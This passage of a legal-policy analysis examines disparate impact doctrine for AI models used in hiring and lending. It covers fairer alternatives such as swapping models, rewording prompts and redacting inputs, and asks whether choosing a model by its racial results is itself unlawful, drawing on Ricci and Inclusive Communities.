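| Another model | Both models' results on the same real files, by group | Both models' ratings compared with later performance or repayment; cost |
| A new prompt | Repeated runs of both prompts on the same files | The same comparison, on files that played no part in writing the prompt |
| Redacted inputs | Runs with and without the hidden details | Proof that the hidden details don't improve prediction |
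| Extracting facts only, with a written rule for the decision | The rule's results by group, and extraction errors by group | The rule's decisions compared with later performance or repayment |

Replacing the model may improve both fairness and accuracy. In Castleman and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 chose better candidates than most of the other models and treated groups almost equally. Changing the prompt is cheaper but less dependable. An instruction to be unbiased removed one model's approval gap in a lending experiment, but similar instructions failed in realistic hiring prompts.

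A plaintiff who proposes redaction as a fairer alternative has to consider the employer's purpose. If the employer in the previous section hid career gaps from its model, the model would recommend 60% of each group, and the employer would have to hold 1,200 interviews instead of 880. The employer could fairly say that this doesn't serve its purpose, so the plaintiff should also propose a higher threshold. If the other criteria treat the groups alike, the employer would then interview 44% of each group, for the same total of 880.

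An alternative can also be an extra step. In 2016, when the Boston police hair-testing case returned to the appeals court, the judges accepted that the test was job-related. But they let the officers pursue their claim that the department had refused the fairer option of following a positive hair test with a series of urine tests. By analogy, an applicant could propose that recruiters read the files of people the model narrowly rejects, though the employer would object to the cost.

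### Is choosing the fairer model itself discrimination?

A lender that replaces model A with model C because of C's ratio is choosing for racial reasons. With model C, about 20 fewer of the next 1,000 comparison applicants would get loans. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral practice is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The mortgage lenders suing New Jersey make a similar argument.

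The main authority against searching for fairer models is *Ricci*. Defenders of the search reply that New Haven discarded the results of an exam that identifiable firefighters had studied for and passed, while a lender that compares models before using any of them takes nothing from anyone. The Court said in *Ricci* that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. In *Inclusive Communities*, it added that mere awareness of race does not make a housing policy unlawful if the policy uses race-neutral tools.

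This reply is strongest before the first model is used. Once a lender has used A, a rejected applicant can ask an expert to run their file through A, and may be able to prove that A would have approved it. Few people who fail a redesigned written exam could prove that they would have passed the original. Rescoring applicants who have already received a decision would be even closer to what New Haven did.

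The Office of Legal Counsel's position also has an internal problem. It accepts that refusing to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller racial effect can be evidence of discrimination by an employer. But an employer can't identify such a practice without comparing racial effects. If adopting it for that reason were also discrimination, the employer could be liable either way. The opinion's claim about neutral practices relies on *Callais*, which concerned voting districts, and on a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case.

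Much depends on how the firm uses data on race.

| Use of data on race | Legal position |
|---|---|
| The model receives race as an input, or the firm sets a different cut-off for each race | Disparate treatment; Title VII expressly bans separate cut-offs on employment tests |
| Training penalises racial gaps, but the finished model doesn't receive race | Disputed |
| The firm compares finished models by their racial results | Disputed, but easier to defend |
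| The firm drops a criterion because it doesn't predict performance or repayment | Low risk, whatever the effect on each group |

Black and colleagues found that some lenders use data on race in model-building. One lender's lawyers approved a search that used race only to measure finished candidate models, and an engineer at another lender said that training a model to reduce racial gaps worked far better than removing one input at a time. The dispute also affects plaintiffs who use Cen and colleagues' method, because the method trains models with a penalty for disparity, and a firm could answer that the proposed alternative would itself be unlawful.

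No court seems to have decided whether a firm may choose between finished models based on their results by race. *Ricci* allows an employer to take race-conscious action under Title VII if it has a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate impact case, but the Court left open whether the Constitution permits even that. Car lenders would have trouble using a similar defence because, under Regulation B, the ECOA now creates no disparate impact liability for them to avoid. The EEOC's withdrawal of its 1979 affirmative action guidelines took effect on 6 July 2026, and according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

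A firm is safest if it tests each criterion's predictive value before looking at its racial effect. If career gaps don't predict job performance, the employer can remove its penalty for them for that reason alone, and both sides of the dispute should accept the change. If career gaps predict performance slightly, the employer has to consider race, because it must decide whether a small gain in prediction justifies a 12-point disparity.
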